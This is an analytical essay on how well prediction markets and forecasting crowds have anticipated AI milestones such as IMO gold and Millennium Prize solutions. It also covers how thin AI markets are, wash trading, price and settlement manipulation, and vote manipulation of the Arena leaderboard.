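OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI had not entered the contest and hired three former medallists to grade its answers.

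The Manifold price was thus more accurate in May, with a squared error of 0.03, than on the eve of the contest, with an error of 0.30. The late sellers weren't necessarily foolish, because traders also had to forecast which problems would be chosen. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If one more problem had been like the sixth, the same two systems would not have won gold.

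Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* stood at 30 cents in April 2025, when another play-money market on the 2025 contest, on Manifold, was at 77%. The contracts had different rules, so the gap isn't good evidence that real-money and play-money traders disagreed about the speed of AI. Kalshi's contract required verification by the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their AI as open source before the contest, as Yudkowsky had noticed in 2022, and neither winning system met that condition.

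Polymarket's contract relied on the Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics. Struct's record of the contract's trades, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, shows about $1 million in volume and final trades at 99.9 cents for NO, despite the two gold-level scores. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* ruled NO because no model the public could use came close.

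*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a commentary written that week, says prediction markets "thought gold this year was unlikely". That fits Kalshi's price and Manifold's last price before the contest, but for much of the previous year Manifold's traders had thought gold was likely.

### Which company will lead

Most real-money AI contracts have much shorter horizons. Polymarket put Google at 70% in October 2026, as 吳 reported, and GPT-5.5 at 64% a week before the announcement. Both prices favored the outcome that occurred.

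These forecasts are respectable, but they don't show much foresight, because the leaderboard is public and the company at the top will often still be there two weeks later. A fair test would compare the market, over many months, with a strategy of always betting on the current leader. It would also include contracts on companies that lost. Polyguana, an archive of settled Polymarket contracts, lists one on whether OpenAI would have the best model at the end of April 2026. It drew $4.0 million in trades and resolved NO. That result counts in the market's favour unless traders gave OpenAI a high chance, but people are unlikely to remember it as a successful prediction.

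Prices have been less stable in markets on who would lead at a more distant date. In Kalshi's market on the best model of 2025, the favourite changed from OpenAI to xAI within about four months. Forecasts should change with the news, but anyone who had planned a year ahead around OpenAI's lead would soon have found that xAI was the favourite.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when Metaculus users began asking whether AI would solve the rest. Their questions sound alike, but each has a different condition.

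*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) had a deadline of July 2025 and resolved NO. In November 2024, the median forecast among its 73 forecasters was 1%. They were right, but someone who expected the first AI solution in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both have answered 1%.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has much stricter conditions. The AI must operate independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish its proof. The median forecast was October 2039 in November 2024, December 2033 in January 2025 and June 2035 in November 2025. The January figure came from only 14 people, so a few new forecasters could have moved it by years. Those 14 also gave a 39% chance that it would happen before 2030, which the median alone does not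 show.

*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a Metaculus question about who will solve the next problem, and it has no early deadline. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. On another Metaculus question, 61 forecasters expected the next solution, by AI or humans, in September 2031, with a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

Together, these two forecasts imply about a 10% chance of an AI solution before October 2028 (0.25 × 0.38), assuming AI's share of the early solutions was also 38%. That share may have been different, and the forecasts came from different groups of people. But the chance could not have been above 25%, because that figure also included human solutions.

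AI solved the next problem less than a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a "blowup" in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). OpenAI also published a proof that a computer can check. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and has passed several independent checks (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A year earlier, the median forecast of 21 Metaculus users for the Riemann hypothesis had been December 2059.

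The crowd was therefore badly wrong about the timing, and its forecasts hardly changed in the year before. Between November 2024 and November 2025, which included the Olympiad gold medals, the probability it gave to AI solving the next problem went from 40% to 38%, and its median date for the next solution moved by about a month.

Even so, the strictest question may stay open for years. Neither proof has met the publication condition, and Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Whether the AI operated independently is also debatable. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Metaculus could therefore rule that the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count even if a journal publishes it in 2027.

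A question that depended on the prize itself would take longer still to resolve. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted before the institute will consider it. The institute has said that formal verification alone isn't enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). So a late forecast for such a question can be accurate even if AI solves the problem much earlier.

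Someone could also have made the opposite mistake with Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. Around December 2025, its 17 traders gave a 22% chance that a particular team at Google DeepMind would publish a solution. OpenAI's success doesn't count, so the low forecast could prove correct even though AI solved the problem.

### The cases side by side

The percentages and dates in this table are the forecasts. A dash means no dated forecast is available, often because no short-horizon contract existed yet.

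| Platform | Question | About a year before | About three months before | Closer to the outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold (play money) | AI scores gold on the 2025 IMO within students' time limits | 69% (second half of 2024) | 77% (April 2025) | 52% (July 2025) | Two gold-level scores, July 2025 |
| Manifold (play money) | AI built before the contest gets IMO gold by 2025 | 81–82% (around New Year 2025) | 82% (May 2025) | 45% (July 2025) | Two gold-level scores, July 2025 |
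| Kalshi (real money) | AI wins IMO gold, verified by two named bodies | — | 30% (April 2025) | — | Gold-level scores, but from systems that were not open source |
| Polymarket (real money) | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | — | — | 64% (a week before) | Yes |
| Polymarket (real money) | Google has the best model at the end of October 2026 | — | — | 70% (13 October) | Yes |
| Metaculus (crowd) | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% (November 2024) | — | — | No |
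| Metaculus (crowd) | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% (November 2025) | — | — | AI solved Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| Metaculus (crowd) | Date of the next Millennium solution | September 2031 (November 2025) | — | — | September 2026 |
| Metaculus (crowd) | Date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 (November 2025) | — | — | November 2026 |
| Metaculus (crowd) | Date of an independent, peer-reviewed AI solution | June 2035 (November 2025) | — | — | Conditions not yet met |

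The table can't show whether real-money markets forecast AI better than crowds do, because no question in it had both a real-money price and a Metaculus forecast. Most of the short-term forecasts came from real-money markets and most of the distant ones from Metaculus, so any difference in accuracy could be due to how far ahead the forecasts looked.

The evidence also can't show that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they are made. Manifold's forecasts on the Olympiad were more accurate months ahead than days ahead, and Prieto found no such effect up to about two years ahead. The worst errors in the table are on dates decades away, but they all concern one subject and all result from one year's advance in AI mathematics.

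### Surprises picked afterwards

The Olympiad and the Millennium problems are in the table because they became famous, partly for being surprising. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct will see some unlikely events happen. If a crowd correctly gives 10% to each of 30 independent events, about three of them will happen, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Looking only at those three could make the crowd seem very inaccurate, even though its probabilities were correct.

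Questions about dates can also bias the record. If people forecast in 2025 that something will happen in 2035, the question can resolve by 2026 only if it happens earlier than they expected. Every such question that has resolved so far therefore makes the crowd look too cautious, while those on which it was too optimistic stay open for years. A fair review would include the open questions and count how many of the events the crowd expected to have happened by now.

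The Millennium forecasts still look bad under that test. The problems come from a fixed list, not one chosen in hindsight, and the crowd expected almost none of them to be solved by 2026. But the two solutions came within eleven weeks of each other and used similar methods, so failing to predict them is closer to one large error than to two separate ones.

Crowds have also overestimated AI progress, but those errors attract less attention. Prieto found some by going through a whole tournament, in which the crowd had expected more papers and faster growth in a supercomputer ranking than occurred.

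Recording prices before the outcomes are known avoids choosing cases by how they turned out. Two of the prices quoted earlier are for questions that haven't resolved yet. 商傳媒 recorded a price of nearly 60 cents for Anthropic to lead LiveBench's coding table when Anthropic's model was two points ahead of OpenAI's best, and Manifold's FrontierMath forecast was 98.9%. Polymarket has also reopened its Olympiad contract for 2026 with the same two judges, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows YES at 82 cents in June. Together with the 22% for DeepMind's Navier–Stokes team, these make four forecasts due to resolve around the end of 2026. If the prices are right, two or three should resolve YES.

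## How much trading stands behind an AI market's price?

AI contracts attract far less money than contracts on elections or sport, and the price of a thinly traded contract may reflect the views of only a few people. Several published figures help a reader judge how thinly a contract is traded. People quote trading volume most often, but it is also the easiest of these figures to fake.

### The order book

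Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. The book for a contract on a model release might look like this:

| Offers to buy YES | Offers to sell YES |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at 28 cents | 50 shares at 32 cents |
| 200 shares at 26 cents | 150 shares at 35 cents |
| 300 shares at 20 cents | 400 shares at 45 cents |

The highest bid is 28 cents a share and the lowest asking price is 32. The 4-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint is 30 cents. Depth is the number of shares on offer at or near these prices, and this order book has little. Someone who buys 200 shares pays 32 cents each for the first 50 and 35 cents each for the other 150, or $68.50. The lowest remaining asking price is then 45 cents, so the midpoint rises to 36.5 cents.

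The 4-cent spread understates what that purchase cost. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) defines the effective spread as twice the distance between the midpoint and the price paid. The buyer paid 34.25 cents on average, 4.25 cents above the midpoint, so the effective spread was 8.5 cents. Dalen also warns that slow traders can still do badly when news arrives, even in a market that looks cheap to trade on average. In an AI market, that might happen in the hour after a model launch, when many outsiders check the price.

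*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured the order books of 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. For contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, the median spread was 4% of the price, or about two cents. Below 10 cents it was 18% of the price, so a contract shown at 5 cents might have buyers at 4.5 cents and sellers at 5.5. Typically, only 14% of the shares available at the ten best prices were at the very best one, so a large buyer soon has to pay more. Over 80% of these markets were on cryptocurrency or sport, so spreads on AI contracts may differ.

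Volume adds up every trade since the market opened, while open interest counts the shares that exist now. Suppose Ana buys 100 YES shares and Ben buys the matching 100 NO shares. Volume and open interest are both 100. If Ana then sells her shares to Carla, who sells them to Dev, volume rises to 300, but open interest stays at 100 because no new shares were created.

Depth near the current price is more useful than open interest or volume, because it determines how much money a mistaken trader needs to move the price and how much a better-informed trader can earn by moving it back. Open interest measures how much money still depends on the outcome. Volume measures only past trading, and a contract that traded heavily last spring may have almost no open orders today.

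Even a tight spread doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) found that Polymarket markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors. They think this is because niche markets attract specialists and few casual bettors. Niche markets may also have easier questions, which would produce the same pattern.

### How much money AI markets attract

In an Asterisk essay, Schwarz counted $25 million in total volume across dozens of markets on which lab would have the top model on a given date, compared with $288 million for markets on a possible US government shutdown. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports that sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92.4% of Polymarket's dollar volume between January 2024 and March 2026, leaving 7.6% for AI and every other subject.

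The money is also spread very unevenly. The table uses figures from Struct for Polymarket and from the tracking site ClearMarket for Kalshi, mostly from June 2026.

| Contract | Exchange | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia is the world's most valuable company on 30 June 2026 | Polymarket | $3.51 million |
| GPT-5.6 comes out by 15 June 2026 | Polymarket | $369,000 |
| Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 to US customers by 15 June 2026 | Polymarket | $213,000 |
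| An AI scores 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Polymarket | $191,000 |
| Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 to US customers by 1 July 2026 | Polymarket | $80,900 |
| An AI solves a FrontierMath open problem (three contracts) | Kalshi | $5,800, $6,100 and $9,000 |

The Kalshi contracts in the last row cover a newer part of the benchmark than the tiers described earlier. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, this part consists of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a computer program can check any proposed answer. A funder trying to judge whether AI will soon do original research would learn more from these contracts than from the release date of GPT-5.6. Yet they had attracted only about $7,000 each, and ClearMarket showed just $131 of trading across all three in the previous day, all of it in one contract. Their prices of 77, 72 and 35 cents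 still look as precise as any others.

Kalshi's COVID markets, including the one that gave Germany's Omicron surge a 3% chance, had about as much money in them. Small stakes help explain how such a price can last. Suppose an epidemiologist thought the chance was 30% and found 500 shares for sale at an average of 5 cents. Buying them all would cost $25 and bring an expected profit of $125, too little to justify several days of modelling. Schwarz considers these volumes too low to be credible and says the markets had several big misses. More money might not have prevented those misses, since a busy market might have missed Omicron too.

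The typical prediction market has very little trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers all 435,672 Polymarket markets that had settled by mid-March 2026. The average trading volume per market was $108,866, but the median was $5,817.

Even these figures are probably too high. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, and simply adding up those records can count both sides of the same trade. Qin and Yang found $60.9 billion of volume in the raw records and $28.6 billion after removing entries that Polymarket's own routing system had created. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's total of $54.4 billion is much closer to the raw figure.

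Some published trading volumes also count shares as dollars. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* that Polymarket reports the number of shares traded with a dollar sign in front of it, so a share that costs a fifth of a cent adds a dollar to the reported volume. One contract on the 2024 Romanian presidential election traded 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million. Schwarz seems to have taken shares for dollars, since the Asterisk essay reports "$327 million bet on Romania's election scandal". The essay's $400 million for Trump's inauguration also matches the number of shares, which sold for $324 million. The $25 million for AI markets may well be too high for the same reason, as may the peak in useful trading that Schwarz found around the 2024 election.

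The number of traders can also mislead, because a price with hundreds of traders behind it could depend mainly on a handful of them. The FrontierMath contract in the table had 365 traders, who traded an average of about $520 each, but most people on Polymarket trade tiny sums. Pew Research Center (2026) studied 11,989 accounts over six weeks and found that the typical user made 46 trades, with an average value of $6.50. Qin and Yang found that among wallets posting standing offers, the top 1% accounted for 84% of the volume on that side of the market. (A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can have many.)

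### What it costs to move a price

In an order book, the cost of moving a price depends on the offers available at the time. That cost is easier to calculate with an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price at which anyone can trade. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, designed the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Dubach mentions this rule as a mechanism of earlier prediction markets.

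If traders hold y YES shares and n NO shares, the formula sets the YES price at

p = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and the total that traders have paid in, apart from a constant, is

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Whoever sets up the market chooses b, which fixes its depth. Buying YES shares leaves n unchanged, so the cost of raising the price from p to a higher price r simplifies to

b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − r))

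With b = $1,000, raising the price from 20% to 40% costs 1,000 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or about $288, and buys 981 shares. The buyer makes $693 if the event happens and loses the $288 if it doesn't. If 20% was the right probability, the shares are worth 981 × 0.2, or $196, so the expected loss is only about $92. Bigger moves cost much more:

| Price moves from 20% to | Shares bought | Cost | Expected loss if 20% was right |
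|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 288 | $65 | $7 |
| 40% | 981 | $288 | $92 |
| 60% | 1,792 | $693 | $335 |
| 80% | 2,773 | $1,386 | $832 |

All these amounts are proportional to b, so with b = $10,000 the move to 40% would cost $2,877. A larger b makes the price harder to move, but it also increases the possible loss to the sponsor, who has to cover the market maker's losses. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $693 when b is $1,000.

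A well-informed trader can expect to earn the same $92 by pushing a wrong price of 40% back to 20% in a market of this depth. Few people would study an AI lab's progress for a week to earn that.

The formula can also be used to describe the depth of an order book, although order books don't follow it. In the earlier example, a $68.50 purchase moved the midpoint from 30% to 36.5%. Dividing $68.50 by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.635) gives about $700, so for a purchase of that size the book was about as deep as a market maker with b = $700. Readers can do the same calculation for any contract whose order book they can see.

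The comparison holds only for a moment, because an automated market maker has to keep trading, while people can cancel their offers as soon as they hear news. An order book can also be much deeper than it looks. If traders with plenty of money believe that 20% is right, they will sell as the price rises, and someone trying to push it to 40% will have to buy from all of them. But when few people are watching, as with the contracts on open maths problems, nobody may respond for hours.

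### How researchers find fake trades

Wash trading means trading with oneself or with partners, so that volume grows while nobody's real position changes. On 16 November 2024, two Polymarket wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 NO shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, always at 98.3 cents. Together with a third wallet, they committed less than $15,000 but added about 656,000 shares to the market's volume, while open interest rose by only 7,291 shares.

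Sirolly and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, used a three-step method to search for such behavior in every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to 12 October 2025.

1. They give each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it traded away at least 99.5% of its largest holding. This alone proves nothing, because honest traders also take profits.
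2. They adjust each score for the company the wallet keeps. The new score is half the starting score plus half the average score of the wallets it traded with, weighted by volume. They repeat this until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds.
3. They choose a cutoff for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, that best separates the suspicious wallets from everyone else. They flag a trade only if both wallets score above the cutoff. If every possible cutoff leaves too much trading between the two groups, they flag nothing in that market.

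In symbols, the second step is

new scoreᵢ = ½ × (starting scoreᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ × scoreⱼ)

where bᵢⱼ is the fraction of wallet i's volume that it traded with wallet j (and has nothing to do with Hanson's b). An honest professional who always closes positions starts at 1. If the people on the other side average 0.2, the professional's score falls to 0.6 after one round. Wallets that trade only with each other, and always close their positions, stay at 1.

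Nobody has a list of proven wash trades to test the method against, so the researchers looked for other signs of common ownership. They used direct transfers of money between wallets to trace one network of 1,028, which had traded $407 million, almost all of it on sport, and lost a total of just $511. The method flagged 99.9% of the trades within this network, but it missed some schemes. It flagged only 9% of the trading within one group of 890 wallets that almost certainly belonged together, partly because some wallets had kept their shares until the market resolved.

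### A quarter of Polymarket's volume

The method flagged 24.2% of shares traded on Polymarket up to October 2025, and 14% of wallets. Flagged trades reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by the following summer, and were back at about 20% in early October 2025. They made up 45% of volume in sport, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in cryptocurrency.

The 24.2% figure is based on the number of shares traded. Wash traders often used very cheap shares, so wash trading may make up a smaller percentage of the dollars traded. In one pattern, groups of wallets passed shares among themselves, and these trades made up 4.7% of all shares traded but only 0.4% of dollars.

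The fake trading was also concentrated in fewer than 10% of markets, and in some of those it made up nearly all the trading. The Romanian contract that appeared to have attracted $327 million was 98.5% wash trading by this estimate.

Researchers disagree about how much wash trading took place in the presidential market, the biggest one. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs had put wash trading at about one-third of volume, and Sirolly and colleagues note that this estimate included the presidential market. They detected none in the Trump and Harris contracts, but only because no cutoff separated the wallets there well enough, so their result is weak evidence that all the trading was genuine.

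The likely motive for fake trading is the hope of free tokens. Crypto companies often launch their own tokens and give some to early users in proportion to their activity. Polymarket traders had long expected the company to do this, and it confirmed in October 2025 that it would. At that time Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so one person could run thousands of wallets at almost no cost. Polymarket also ranked the markets on its home page by 24-hour volume, so fake trades could draw attention to a contract.

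None of this requires the price to change. MAY175 and MAY176 traded at 98.3 cents every time because they wanted volume and had no view on the outcome. Anyone who saw the total volume might have concluded that many people had weighed the evidence and agreed on the price, but most of the trading did not reflect anyone's opinion.

Wash trades can also distort the last traded price in a very thin market. In December 2024, two linked wallets opened a position in a contract on an American football award with YES at 5.1 cents, then closed it within two minutes at 1.6 cents. Nobody else traded in between, but a website that displayed the last traded price would have shown the probability falling by about two-thirds.

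### Later estimates and technology markets

Later figures are lower, but they come from different methods. Dubach examined 6.4 million trades from 28 February to 27 March 2026 and found that the median market had a wash share of 1% and the highest had 22%. Dubach's test catches only wallets that trade with themselves or swap sides with the same partner within about four minutes. It would miss a ring that passes shares through a dozen wallets, so these figures are lower bounds. Wash trading may also have declined, since Qin and Yang report that Polymarket phased in fees between January and March 2026, making it more expensive to trade with oneself.

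Qin and Yang give the only estimate close to AI, a median wash share of zero for 3,969 science and technology markets. That median doesn't rule out substantial wash trading, because when more than nine in ten markets have none, the median is zero however much there is in the rest. Their median for sport is also zero, although Sirolly and colleagues flagged 45% of sport volume over much of the same period.

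Some AI contracts resemble the ones that attracted wash traders. Wash traders can create the most volume with cheap shares, because the same money buys more of them. In sport, this drew them to teams with almost no chance of winning. By the Columbia estimate, wash trading made up 93% of the volume in the Sacramento Kings' contract for the 2025 basketball championship. Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best AI model also include companies priced below one cent. The trading volume in those companies' shares deserves more suspicion than the volume in the favourite's, although none of these studies tested AI contracts separately.

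## Can someone push an AI market's price or its outcome?

People can manipulate a prediction market in three ways: by trading to move the displayed price, by interfering with the event or measurement that decides the payout, or by influencing the ruling when traders dispute an outcome. In AI markets, only the first has been documented, and it was done by researchers running an experiment. There is strong evidence that traders have interfered with the measurement behind Bitcoin contracts, and there are serious allegations about rulings on political contracts. Some AI contracts have the same weaknesses.

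### Trading to move the price

Some people would accept a loss on a trade if others acted on the resulting price. An AI company looking for investors could buy shares that pay out if its model is ranked best that year, and a campaigner could bid up a contract on an AI accident before a vote on a safety law. Unlike wash traders, who want volume whatever the price, these buyers would need the price to stay wrong long enough for a journalist or official to see it.

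Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make a market more accurate. Someone who pays 40 cents for a share worth 20 gives the seller an expected profit of 20 cents. Traders who know such buyers are around have more reason to spend time and money working out the true odds, and this extra research can improve the market's accuracy more than the manipulation harms it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites this argument as one reason economists have worried little about manipulation, but the paper's own findings are much less reassuring.

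The early evidence also suggested that manipulation doesn't last. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in 2006 that traders in a laboratory market expected biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Rhode and Strumpf studied a century of attempts to move the odds on American elections, made 15 experimental bets on the Iowa markets in 2000, and concluded that prices soon recover. Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets at racetracks in the 1990s, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

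Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, explain why this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. Fifteen bets in two related markets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. Laboratory traders are mostly students betting on abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn. The experimenters give them the information they need, which nobody can do for traders betting on AI in 2035.

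Rasooly and Rozzi's own experiment was much larger. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, each with at least ten traders. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned the markets to three groups. In the first group they bought YES until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought NO until it fell by 5, and in the third they did nothing. Moving a market's price never cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, about $2 at the time.

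Immediately after the trades, average prices in the YES and NO groups were 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone a quarter of the push in a week but less than half of it in two months. After 60 days, the price of a market that the researchers had pushed up by 5 points was still, on average, almost 3 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

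Rasooly and Rozzi's model of trading helps explain why the correction was incomplete. The manipulator keeps the YES shares, so the price can return to its old level only if other traders hold more NO shares than before. Cautious traders take on that extra risk only at a better price. In a simulation with 11 such traders, they eventually undid only about 40% of the push. The correction is larger when more traders share the risk. It is smaller when traders treat the new price as evidence, and if they adopt that price as their own belief, they don't correct it at all.

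Traders undid 51% of the push within a week in markets where trading over the previous 24 hours had been above the median, compared with 19% in quieter markets. Recovery was also faster in markets with more traders (33% against 17%) and on questions that Metaculus also covered (47% against 23%), but these two differences were not quite statistically significant. If the Metaculus difference is real, it is probably because traders can check the price against an outside estimate and see that it has moved for no good reason.

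The researchers repeated the experiment with real money when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved 110 prices by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. Six days later the effect had shrunk but was still visible. The sample was too small to show whether real money speeds up the correction.

An error of 3 points would rarely change a decision about AI, but these were single, cheap trades. Rasooly and Rozzi think a manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly, though they suspect other traders would not believe a very large jump in price. They excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because very distant markets are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledge that such markets, which include most AGI contracts, may be relatively easy to manipulate.

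### When one trader has much of the money

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily pushed up Trump's price. On 30 October, Trump's price on Polymarket implied a 67% chance of winning (Schwartz, 2024, *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*), well above the 50% or 51% that poll-based models averaged over the campaign's last month. But we can't tell a trader's motive from the trades alone, because someone who thinks a candidate is underpriced places the same orders as someone who wants the candidate to look stronger.

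Smart and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how much money such a trader, or "whale", needs. It has 100 ordinary traders who receive noisy but unbiased information about an election, and one whale who never changes their mind. For the mathematics, they assume that traders bet in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price, the same rule that Wolfers and Zitzewitz used in their reply to Manski. Suppose the whale has a share ρ of all the money and values the contract at W, while the other traders on average value it at its true worth, v. Purchases and sales balance at the price p for which

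(1 − ρ)(v − p) + ρ(W − p) = 0

and rearranging gives

p − v = ρ(W − v)

The error in the price is therefore the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. A whale with 15% of the money who overrates a candidate by 20 points raises the price by 3 points. In the simulations, the whale overrated the candidate by 10 points and needed about 40% of the money to cause a noticeable error. The distortion lasted longer when the other traders were slow to learn or copied the market price very closely, but moderate copying made little difference.

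This is fairly reassuring for a presidential election, where 40% of the money is an enormous sum, but less so for AI. Kalshi's contracts on unsolved maths problems had drawn only about $7,000 each in total trading, so a few thousand dollars could easily be 40% of the money in one of them. The simulated traders also receive new information about the truth at every step, which brings the price back. Traders in an AGI contract for 2035 get far less new information, and anyone who bets against a manipulator may wait years to be paid. Manipulation is likely to last longest when a contract is thinly traded, resolves far in the future and attracts few people who know more than the public. Many of the AI contracts that matter most for long-term strategy fit that description.

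### Moving the number that decides the payout

A trader can also try to change the result a contract settles on, rather than the contract's price. In September 2024, Polymarket had a small side market that settled on the price in its main presidential market. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports allegations that wealthy traders placed large orders in the main market to win a $4 million pot in the side market. Traders could win the side market by moving the main market's price past a threshold by the deadline, without predicting the election.

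Dai and colleagues have much stronger evidence from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Each contract paid a dollar if Bitcoin's price ended a five-minute window at or above where it started. Polymarket used a combined price from many exchanges, and until August 2026 it took a single reading at the close. A trader who had bet on a rise could therefore buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to try to lift its price to the starting level or higher.

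After the contracts launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of a window. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was priced near 50 cents, where a small push could decide the result. In those close cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news would normally last.

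Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of windows in which the final burst of buying or selling was largest relative to earlier trading. In ordinary windows, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time. When the burst went against that side, the side lost 34% of the time.

The 34% doesn't prove intent, because any large late move in Bitcoin will make some favourites lose. The trades could also have been hedges by people who had sold the contracts and wanted protection against losses. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, and that hedgers would have bought gradually through the window instead of all at once at the end.

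They also found 821 blockchain wallets that together made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. They selected these wallets partly because each had made at least $2,000 in those windows, so the group was certain to show a profit. The stronger evidence is that the same wallets roughly broke even in all the other windows.

The best evidence comes from a rule change. The paper's first version came out on 30 June 2026, and Polymarket announced a new settlement method on 30 July. It began using an average price on 7 August, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price a sixth as much. The table shows how often the less likely side won in the 79 days before the switch and in the 79 days from 14 August.

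| Favourite's market probability | Before: late push for the other side | Before: ordinary windows | After: late push for the other side | After: ordinary windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers measured the favourite's chance ten seconds before the close in the earlier period and 60 seconds before it in the later one. Averaging would also weaken innocent late price moves. But people trading Bitcoin for unrelated reasons would have had no reason to stop, and the extra late trading in close contests disappeared. The 921 wallets that met the researchers' test for manipulators before the switch made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows before it and $8,000 afterwards.

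Longer contracts were safer too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract originally used the same single reading, but late trading rose by only about 7% and did not reverse. Over a longer window, Bitcoin's price is more likely to end up far from its starting level, so a push of the same size changes the result less often.

### Votes on Arena

Many AI contracts also depend on a single reading of a number that outsiders can influence. In Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, the winner was the company with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. The margin can be so small that alphabetical order decides the winner. Under the rules of Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, Google would beat xAI if the other tie-breakers left them level.

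Arena's scores come from users' votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested a simulated, offline copy of the site and found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. The real site already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on further protection, including logins and tests to tell people from bots, and concluded that these measures would make an attack much more expensive. The thousand-vote figure is therefore not an estimate of what it would take to manipulate Arena today.

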